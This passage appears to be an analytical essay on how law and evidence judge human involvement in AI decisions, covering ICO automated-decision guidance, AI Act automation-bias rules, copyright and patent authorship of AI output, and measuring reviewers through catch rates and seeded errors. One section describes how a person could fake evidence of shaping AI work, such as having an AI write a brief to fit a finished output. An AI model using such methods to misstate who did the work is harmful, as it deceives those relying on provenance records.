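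Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should understand the system's logic and limitations and consider the data behind the decision. They should do this every time, while they can still change the result, and the organisation should record how they were involved. The organisation must also consider how much the decision relies on profiling, in which software evaluates or predicts things about a person, because reviewers may find a profile hard to challenge.

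Under this test, Paul's 300 rejections would count as solely automated. He could have changed any letter, and may have been competent to do so, but he never opened the applications. Ruth compared each draft with the applicant's file, so her decisions would probably count as human, including the 288 in which she changed nothing.

One criterion in the ICO's draft fits Ruth's case awkwardly. The reviewer should assess the decision "to ensure actual impact on the outcome", but a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct draft has no impact on the outcome. The ICO presumably doesn't mean the criterion literally. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager acted on the system's flag.

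Designing the system does not count as human involvement in its decisions. The ICO reasons that people design a system long before it makes any real decisions, so they cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome. If Ruth had spent a week on the criteria and then sent the letters without reading them, every applicant would have received a solely automated decision. The rule is meant to ensure that someone considers whether the result is right for the particular applicant, and nobody would have done that. In one sense the rule undervalues Ruth's work, since her criteria would have influenced all 300 outcomes.

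The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and a machine refuses the others, a human made the decision and the machine only applied it. Shaping the decision in advance can therefore be enough on its own when it leaves the system nothing to judge. The same seems true of a rule that applicants must hold a licence, if they tick a box to say whether they have one. But if an AI system has to work that out from a CV, it is evaluating personal information, and the ICO would probably treat the result as the system's decision. That is also the step where the system is likely to make a mistake.

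Under the ICO's rule against relying on spot checks, the review method with the best legal classification isn't always the one that finds the most errors. Suppose Ruth studied 30 of the 300 letters closely and sent the rest unread. She might discover a fault that affected many applicants more quickly than if she had read all 300 in a hurry, but the other 270 applicants would still have received solely automated decisions. The rule makes sense in a law that gives rights to each individual.

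### Green candidates and red candidates

The ICO's recruitment report draws on work with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions.

Typically, a tool gave each candidate a score for "fit", based on a written application or a skills test. Employers said that hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who advanced. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers had volunteered, so the findings may not be typical of recruitment in general, and employers with something to hide were probably less likely to volunteer.

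In the report's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated. A manager can thus make human decisions about some applicants and automated ones about others on the same afternoon, even though her job description and training are the same for both.

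Her habit also hides some of the tool's mistakes. If the tool labels a weak candidate green, she will probably find out when she reads the answers or at the interview. But she won't read the answers of a strong candidate it labels red, so she has no reason to doubt the tool.

The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. In the second case, candidates must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They also have a right to information about the decision. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that, under the draft guidance, this information has to concern the actual outcome and cannot just repeat the privacy notice.

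The second option may be better for candidates than it sounds. A candidate whom a manager rejects at a glance gets no proper review, and the employer is unlikely to mention any right to one because it believes a human has already decided. If the employer is open about the automation, the candidate can at least ask a person to look again. Employers may also prefer this option, since they only have to review the candidates who object.

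The weakness is that people must know they can object and must also suspect that something went wrong. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, almost 40% of people did not know they could ask for a human to step in, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

UK law now permits most automated decisions, so a UK employer has less reason than an EU one to pretend that a human made them. Employers have more reason to pretend when a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They may automate such a decision only with the person's explicit consent, or on grounds of substantial public interest where a contract or a law also provides a basis.

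The guidance was open for consultation until 29 May 2026 and still appears to be a draft. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising from 13 November, describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on the subject and gave companies until 20 November to submit evidence about AI agents for it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. (A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September.) The criteria could therefore still change, but Article 22A is already law.

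### When a score is already the decision

EU regulators read "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR much as the ICO reads Article 22A. In 2017 a group of national authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and that a decision given only a token review still falls under the article, as Rijo explains. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in a 2025 draft that reviewers need real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted.

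The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA could have said that it only supplied a number, and the lender that its own staff had made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

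The SCHUFA test is close to a test of what difference the reviewer made. It also makes it harder for the company that produces a score and the company that uses it to shift responsibility onto each other. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells a recruitment tool might itself be making automated decisions if its customers reject nearly everyone the tool labels red.

It is hard to tell from results alone how strongly someone relied on a score. Suppose two loan officers each follow a scoring system's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100. One investigates every application independently and usually agrees with the system. The other clicks "accept" and overrules the system only when the applicant is a friend. Only the second officer draws strongly on the score in any sense that should worry a court, but a judge would need evidence of how each officer worked to know that.

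The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly argues that a process is in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It says organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should therefore presume that the system is acting alone. The EDPS presents this as practical advice and does not claim to be interpreting the law.

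Formal authority to override an algorithm can mean little in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so effectively.

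EU law on this point may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, even those a human could have made. The plan was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land. If it becomes law, EU companies will probably have less to gain from claiming that a human decided.

### Awareness of automation bias

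Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit. Overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

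These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

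One objection to the rule is that people who know about a bias can still have it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiments, training about automation bias only partly helped, and participants still overlooked problems that the aid had missed. A provider could nevertheless treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this a serious risk. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, it should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. Courts have had no occasion to rule on that reading because the duties are not in force.

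The Act may also place the duty on the wrong company, because it mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the overseer's screen, but the deployer decides how many cases the overseer has to review in an hour and how to respond when the work slows down. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 could plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty. They also point out that a measure such as a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

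Either reading would be difficult to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong approval does not show why the reviewer approved it. Researchers normally need many decisions, and often an experiment, to demonstrate a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on experts, who could examine the reviewers' working conditions or time stamps for signs of inattention.

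People sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from other researchers, a provider promises that its recruitment tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. A human overseer reviews the list and leaves it unchanged. The overseer may have deferred to the tool, or may have thought about it and judged the selection fair.

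A provider anxious to comply might also display doubts about correct outputs. Overseers would then reject more of those outputs, and some applicants would lose a job interview because a person wrongly overruled the machine.

Another problem is that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and providers can sometimes decide for themselves that theirs are not high-risk. They can do so, for example, if a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier note that this exemption does not account for the fact that reviewers can rely too heavily on such a system too. Here too, a company can escape duties by describing its product as support for a human.

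Compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under the GDPR. A bank could buy a well-designed system and appoint trained overseers who understand automation bias, and its loan decisions could still count as automated under *SCHUFA* if the staff relied decisively on the score.

### Powers, conduct and results

Some legal tests assess what reviewers are allowed to do, others what they actually do, and others how well their reviews work. The table also includes the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is voluntary.

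| Test | Reviewer's powers | Reviewer's conduct | Results of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO reads it | Authority, discretion and competence to change the decision | Considers each decision before it takes effect | Not tested |
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Not enough to make the decision human | How heavily the decision rests on the machine's output | Not tested |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can override or stop the system, with training and support | Can remain aware of automation bias | Possibly, since oversight must be effective |
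| EDPS checklist | Can override the system and halt it without reprisal | Limited workload, with reaction times on record | Error detection rate, including for planted errors |

Powers are the easiest of these to prove but also the easiest to fake, because an employer can just write them into a job description. Conduct is better evidence. Logs can show whether a manager opened a red candidate's answers and for how long, although a manager who knows about the logs can leave the page open without reading them. The ICO's request for a record of human involvement is weaker than it looks if a ready-made sentence such as "I have reviewed this application" satisfies it.

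Test results are the hardest evidence to fake, at least if the reviewers don't know which errors someone has planted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) intends its checklist as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not as a formal test of compliance. The checklist also includes how often reviewers override the system, which is poor evidence on its own.

The GDPR and its UK version protect a person's interest in having someone consider their case. A reviewer can do that properly and still get the case wrong, which is a reason for the laws not to judge a review by its results. As with privilege, errors do not change the classification, so a decision can count as human even if the review had little chance of catching a mistake.

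The online workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were free to reject any figure, yet they missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If they had been making decisions about people, their lack of competence would probably have been the only problem under the UK test. An employer could have answered that objection with a certificate from a short training course.

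## What shows that a person shaped the output?

The best evidence that a person shaped AI work is a record of particular choices and some sign that the output would have been different without them. Specialists in copyright and patent law have had to work out what counts as such evidence, because those laws give rights only to people who contributed something of their own. Mathematicians are now arguing about the same question.

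### Why a prompt is usually not enough

US copyright protects expression, such as the words of a story or the lines of a drawing, but not the ideas behind it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025), copyright can protect the output of generative AI only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

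The Office concluded that prompts alone don't usually meet this test. It treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, like a client telling a painter what to paint, while the system decides how to carry it out. To illustrate this, the Office prompted an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, as the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* points out, and the picture included a human hand that the Office hadn't requested.

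The Office also rejected the argument that many rounds of prompting add up to authorship. In its view, repeatedly revising a prompt gives someone more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one.

This argument is convincing when someone repeats a vague request until something attractive turns up, but less so when they look at the cat, ask for a smaller pipe and get one, since that prompt changed the picture as intended. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office limiting its conclusion to "current generally available technology". Models now follow detailed instructions more closely than they did then, so the argument has probably weakened, although the system still determines the cat's breed if nobody mentions it.

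Two other kinds of contribution can be enough. One is a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, such as an uploaded sketch whose lines are still visible. The other is a creative arrangement or modification of the system's output. In both cases, the person can show that something in the result came from them.

Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a person can shape a work without qualifying for copyright in it. Ruth's criteria influenced all 300 rejection letters, but the criteria would probably count as ideas and give her no copyright in the wording. A refusal to register a work therefore doesn't show that the person's direction was only a formality.

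### Thirty-five edits to a picture

Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by inpainting an AI-generated image. He marked areas of the image, had the system generate new content for them, and selected from the versions it offered. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports about 35 edits.

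The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in August 2024 but reversed its decision on January 30, 2025. According to Lamansky's *AI-Generated Art*, Keirsey had sent more evidence in between, including a time-lapse video of the picture being made. Invoke (2025) says it claimed rights only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not in the individual parts. The Office had earlier taken a similar approach to a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures, registering the text and the overall arrangement but not the pictures (*U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, 2025).

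The video was good evidence because it showed what the picture looked like before and after Keirsey's choices, which the finished picture could not have shown. Invoke made the work to demonstrate that such pictures could qualify, so it had a motive to create a helpful record, much as Monroe Adlman had a motive to write a helpful engagement letter. But an engagement letter is only a promise that someone will direct the work, whereas the video showed Keirsey doing it.

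Copyright requires only a small amount of creativity, so the registration is evidence that Keirsey shaped the picture, but perhaps only slightly. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that the edits took ten minutes and that a viewer might see little difference between the first image and the last.

To help other applicants, Invoke then developed a tool that produces provenance records, which document how a user made an image. The tool should help artists who really do work this way, but it could also help someone who has read about the case and makes 35 pointless edits to get a similar record.

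*AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025), from the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that inpainting is itself a form of prompting. It argues that the only question should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. That seems right in principle. In practice, though, inpainting helps an examiner see what each choice did, because it ties the choice to a place in the picture.

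### What the courts have left open

The leading US court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), gives little guidance on how much a person has to contribute. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office. As in *Heppner*, the claimant's own account kept the court from reaching the most interesting question, which here was how much human contribution is enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

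Jason Allen's copyright dispute directly raises the question of what shows that a person shaped an AI system's output. Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he generated with the AI system Midjourney. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times to get the initial version. The Office refused registration because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney generated, and he sued.

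Allen compares his use of AI to using a camera, while the U.S. Copyright Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Office asked the court for judgment in January, in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). No ruling seems to have followed, so no US court appears to have decided whether prompts alone can make someone an author.

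The camera comparison is partly persuasive, because copyright protects a photograph of a forest even though the photographer didn't choose the position of any leaf. But the photographer decides where to stand and when to press the shutter, and can see through the viewfinder what those decisions will produce. Allen had to try a prompt to find out what it would do.

### The idea in the inventor's mind

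Patent law is about ideas, so it covers some of what copyright leaves out. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention. US courts define conception as forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete and working invention. A goal is not enough, so a chemist who wants a drug that blocks a certain enzyme has conceived nothing patentable until she has a particular solution in mind. Once she does, other people can carry it out without becoming inventors, provided the work takes only ordinary skill.

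*Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994) shows how the test works. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome thought that a compound called AZT might treat HIV, and sent it to government scientists, who found that it worked against the virus in human cells. A rival company argued that the government scientists were inventors too. For five of the six patents, the appeals court held that they were not, because Burroughs Wellcome had the complete idea before the tests and the government scientists only confirmed it. As evidence, the company had a draft patent application written before it received the results. Courts want such evidence because they don't accept an inventor's testimony about conception on its own, for much the same reason that Judge Leval gave little weight to Sequa's sworn statements.

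In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under that guidance, the Office asked whether a person had made a significant contribution to the invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The Office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and software, and says that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. When one person has worked with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

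Suppose the chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks the enzyme, and it returns a structure that works. She had only a goal, so it is hard to see how she conceived the molecule, however much effort she put into testing it. If she had designed the molecule herself and asked the system to work out a routine way of making it, she would almost certainly be the inventor. The difficult cases are in between, such as when the system lists a thousand structures and she sees why one is promising. The comparison to laboratory equipment doesn't help much in these cases, because the equipment doesn't propose molecules.

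The rule also gives people a reason to overstate their part. An application needs a human inventor, and the Patent Office normally presumes that the people named on it are the true inventors. A false claim of conception may go untested unless a competitor challenges the patent in court.

### Who signs a proof that an AI found?

Academic authorship usually combines credit for a result with responsibility for its correctness. AI-generated proofs can separate the two, because the people responsible for a proof's correctness may have contributed none of its ideas.

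The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026, says that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

By contrast, OpenAI's May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit-distance problem in geometry listed only "OpenAI" as author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), when a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepted responsibility for correctness but said that claiming human authorship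 of a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how it came about. Finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's prices, and humans then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a blog post defending the declaration, points out that OpenAI's practice conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher. The ACM doesn't accept groups as authors, and every author must be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. In a private message quoted in the post, one of the declaration's authors complained that OpenAI was cleverly taking "all responsibility and no credit".

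There is a good argument for requiring a human name on a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems do not qualify as authors because they cannot be morally responsible for what they contribute. He wants the scientists who use them to oversee them carefully, disclose what they did and answer questions about the work. But scientists can do all this without claiming the ideas. If a journal requires every paper to have an author who made a substantial contribution, and the AI system found the whole argument, the scientists have to either exaggerate their contribution or publish elsewhere. Here OpenAI's statement is more informative than an ordinary byline, because OpenAI openly discloses that humans did not shape the argument.

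Stating who did what would avoid much of the problem. In a physics example from Anthropic (2026), human researchers identified the research problem, set up the framework and verified the result, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 supplied a formula they had not found. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals should require this kind of detailed disclosure. He says in the essay that he used an AI model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. This is far more informative than "the author used AI", though readers still have to take his word for it.

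### Signs of shaping, and how to fake them

These disputes suggest four things to look for when deciding whether a person shaped AI work. People can fake all four, but some take more effort to fake.

*Specific constraints set beforehand.* Instructions are good evidence of shaping if they ruled out something the system would otherwise have done. "Reject anyone without a current licence" does this far more than "reject weak candidates", which barely does it at all. Even an exact constraint can show little about the person who set it. A request to prove a famous conjecture specifies the result completely, but anyone could have copied it from a textbook. A person can also fake this evidence in a few seconds by giving the finished output to an AI system and asking for a detailed brief that fits it. A brief is therefore much stronger evidence if someone else received a copy before the work began,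 or if it contains requests that the output failed to meet.

*Rejected alternatives.* Turning down an option shows that the person had a choice and used it. The evidence is stronger if they gave a reason and the next version reflected it. Someone who only picks a favourite from twenty pictures decides which one people will see, but not how it looks. It also matters who rejected the options. In September 2026 Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. It tried 650 ideas that failed along the way, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. A list of those ideas would look like strong evidence of human judgement to someone who didn't know that Claude had rejected them. Alternatives are also easy to fake, because an AI system can produce a dozen inferior versions after the decision.

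*Edits that change substance.* Comparing the system's draft with the final version gives the most direct evidence, because it shows what the person added or removed. An edit counts if it changes the meaning, as when "the applicant has no licence" becomes "the applicant's licence has expired". Someone could fake a substantive edit by asking the system to put a mistake in the draft and then correcting it, or by asking a second AI system to do the editing. An automatically saved earlier copy of the draft would expose the first trick but not the second.

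*Ability to explain the choices.* Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire mathematicians, because papers alone no longer show what a person can do. These methods could also help show who shaped a piece of work. A person who can't say why a proof takes one route instead of another probably didn't choose it. A good explanation is weaker evidence, because a person can study the finished work, or have an AI system explain it, and then give a fluent account of decisions they never made. Even an honest person may do this without noticing, like the pilots who remembered warnings that had never appeared. Questions about what the person considered and dropped are harder to prepare for than questions about the finished work, especially if the examiner can compare the answers with saved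 drafts.

Writing style is a poor guide by comparison. The Silicon Reckoner post reports running OpenAI's statement through an AI-text detector, which flagged the sentence about how misleading it would be to claim human authorship as AI-written. The post gives no opinion on the detector's reliability. Even if the detector was right, someone at OpenAI may have decided on the policy and asked a model to word it. Who wrote the prose and who had the ideas are separate questions, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists them separately.

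### What a long prompt log shows

A long prompt log shows effort, but it can also be a sign that the person had little control, since someone who needs hundreds of attempts may be unable to make the system do what they want. Allen's 624 prompts could have come from a careful artist gradually approaching a picture he had in mind, or from someone who kept generating images until he liked one. Telling these apart would require the images that each prompt produced. If he asked for a larger window and the next image had one, the log is good evidence that he shaped the picture. If the images changed in ways unrelated to his requests, it shows only that he selected one of them.

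Some prompts contain no direction. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude then worked for a day and a half, coordinated about 60 subordinate agents, produced 31 million tokens (pieces of text) and improved the Riemann-related bound. Without the encouragement there might have been no second run, but it contained no mathematics and anyone could have typed it.

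A short log can record a great deal of influence. An engineer who spends a month on a specification and pastes it into a single prompt may have determined nearly everything that matters about the result.

Logs can also miss human influence from outside the conversation. In September 2026 a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed Anthropic's claim that Claude had made a biological discovery on its own. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched that research, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Claude did draw on the team's research, which the match doesn't prove, a log of the session that produced the discovery might not show it.

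A better test is whether different prompts lead to different results. Researchers ran something like this test by accident in 2026. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in California worked separately on the same problem with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They used the model in different ways but arrived at the same result, and both teams credited the model with the core ideas. This suggests that neither team's way of directing the model made much difference to what it found, though both teams chose the problem.

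An investigator could do the same on purpose by giving the model the task without the person's instructions, and repeating this several times because outputs vary by chance. If the results keep matching the original in everything important, the instructions probably contributed little. Judges cannot do this with a human expert, who will remember the first investigation. It won't always work with AI either, because companies withdraw old models and an agent's results can depend on files and websites that have since changed. The test also requires the original prompts, which Naomi Oreskes's team did not keep.

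## What shows that a person checked the output?

A person who checks AI output properly changes most of the wrong items and leaves most of the right ones alone. The best evidence of checking therefore comes from testing reviewers on items whose correct answers someone else already knows. Many organisations rely on easier measures, such as how often reviewers object or how long they take, but a careless reviewer can score the same as a careful one on those measures.

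### Two reviewers who object equally often

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each go through all 1,000. Reviewer A rejects 50 outputs, of which 45 are wrong. Reviewer B also rejects 50, but picks them at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones.

Both reviewers rejected 5% of the outputs, so they have the same override rate. But the 950 outputs that A approved contain only five errors, or about 0.5%. The 950 that B approved contain 47 or 48 errors, or about 5%, the same rate as if nobody had checked them.

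Two other rates distinguish the two reviewers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The table also includes a third reviewer, who approves everything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Catch rate | 90% | about 5% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | about 0.5% | about 5% | 0% |
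| Errors among approved outputs | about 0.5% | about 5% | 5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 99% | about 90.5% | 95% |

The override rate misleads because it mixes the other two:

override rate = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share correct × false-alarm rate)

The override rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.005 for A and 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 for B, which is about 0.05 in both cases. Even a manager who knows the system's exact error rate can't work out the catch rate from the override rate, because the false-alarm rate is also unknown.

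Overall accuracy isn't much better. The reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time, more often than B, without reading anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in job tests where candidates may use AI. It defines the "AI floor" as the success rate of a candidate who just submits the AI's answer. The higher the floor, the less a good score shows about the person.

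An override rate of zero can be a warning that nobody is checking the output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That conclusion is reasonable after thousands of outputs but not after a hundred. If one output in 200 is wrong, a batch of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, and even a careful reviewer would then have nothing to reject.

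A high rate of intervention is weak evidence that a person checked the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such rates don't distinguish staff who understood an AI system's code from staff who kept asking for new versions until one ran.

### Ability to tell right from wrong

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from their readiness to object. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Langer, Baum and Schlicker proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

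The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some correct ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs give. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher c means that the reviewer is more reluctant to object. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then:

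d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 3.8, which is very high. Reviewer B has a d′ of zero, because B is as likely to reject a correct output as a wrong one.

Suppose their manager tells both to object more. B starts rejecting half of all outputs and catches half of the errors, but B's d′ is still zero. If A lowers the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, A catches about 49 of the 50 errors instead of 45 but rejects 26 correct outputs instead of five. A's ability to tell errors from correct outputs hasn't changed, and whether the new threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

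A reviewer who seldom objects may be acting sensibly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal detection model to show that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, a general tendency to accept its advice improves the results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two ways of presenting AI advice may lead to equally accurate decisions even though one of them makes people need more evidence before they object.

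Research on "appropriate reliance" measures much the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate. Some researchers report the two separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Separate figures are more useful here because a combined one doesn't show which mistake people are making.

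Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Each volunteer saw three genuine matches and nine pairs of different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm would have matched by mistake. The mistakes came from three ranges of the algorithm's security setting. Volunteers missed 8.5% of the mistakes from the loosest range and 21% of those from the strictest. Between those ranges, d′, the measure in signal detection theory of how well they distinguished mistakes from genuine matches, fell from 1.81 to 1.24.

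At a stricter setting, the algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but the people it still confuses look more alike. As an AI system improves, its reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of its errors even if they work just as carefully. Reviewers' misses also varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy, so a catch rate measured with one system may not hold for its replacement.

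The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. At a border where five of every 1,000 matches were wrong, a reviewer with the same error rates would catch about four impostors and turn away more than 300 honest travellers. The number turned away would probably be much lower in practice, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs that the algorithm scored as least alike. But the volunteers never saw the algorithm's answer, so the study did not measure automation bias, which might lead reviewers at work to miss more impostors.

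Catch rates also count all errors equally, although a misspelt name matters less than an unfair rejection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It therefore makes sense to calculate a separate catch rate for serious errors.

### How airports plant threats

An organisation usually cannot calculate a catch rate from ordinary work, because its records leave out the errors nobody noticed. It can include errors discovered later, but some are never discovered. Seeded errors avoid this problem, because whoever plants them knows where they all are.

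Airports have done this for decades when screening baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the system worked at one European airport:

1. The airport keeps a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats.
2. While a screener is working, the system projects one of these onto the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, in a random position. It aims to do this for 2.9% of bags.
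3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag.
4. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each planted threat, which gives a catch rate for every screener.

EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

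Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real items. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure something that matters in real work.

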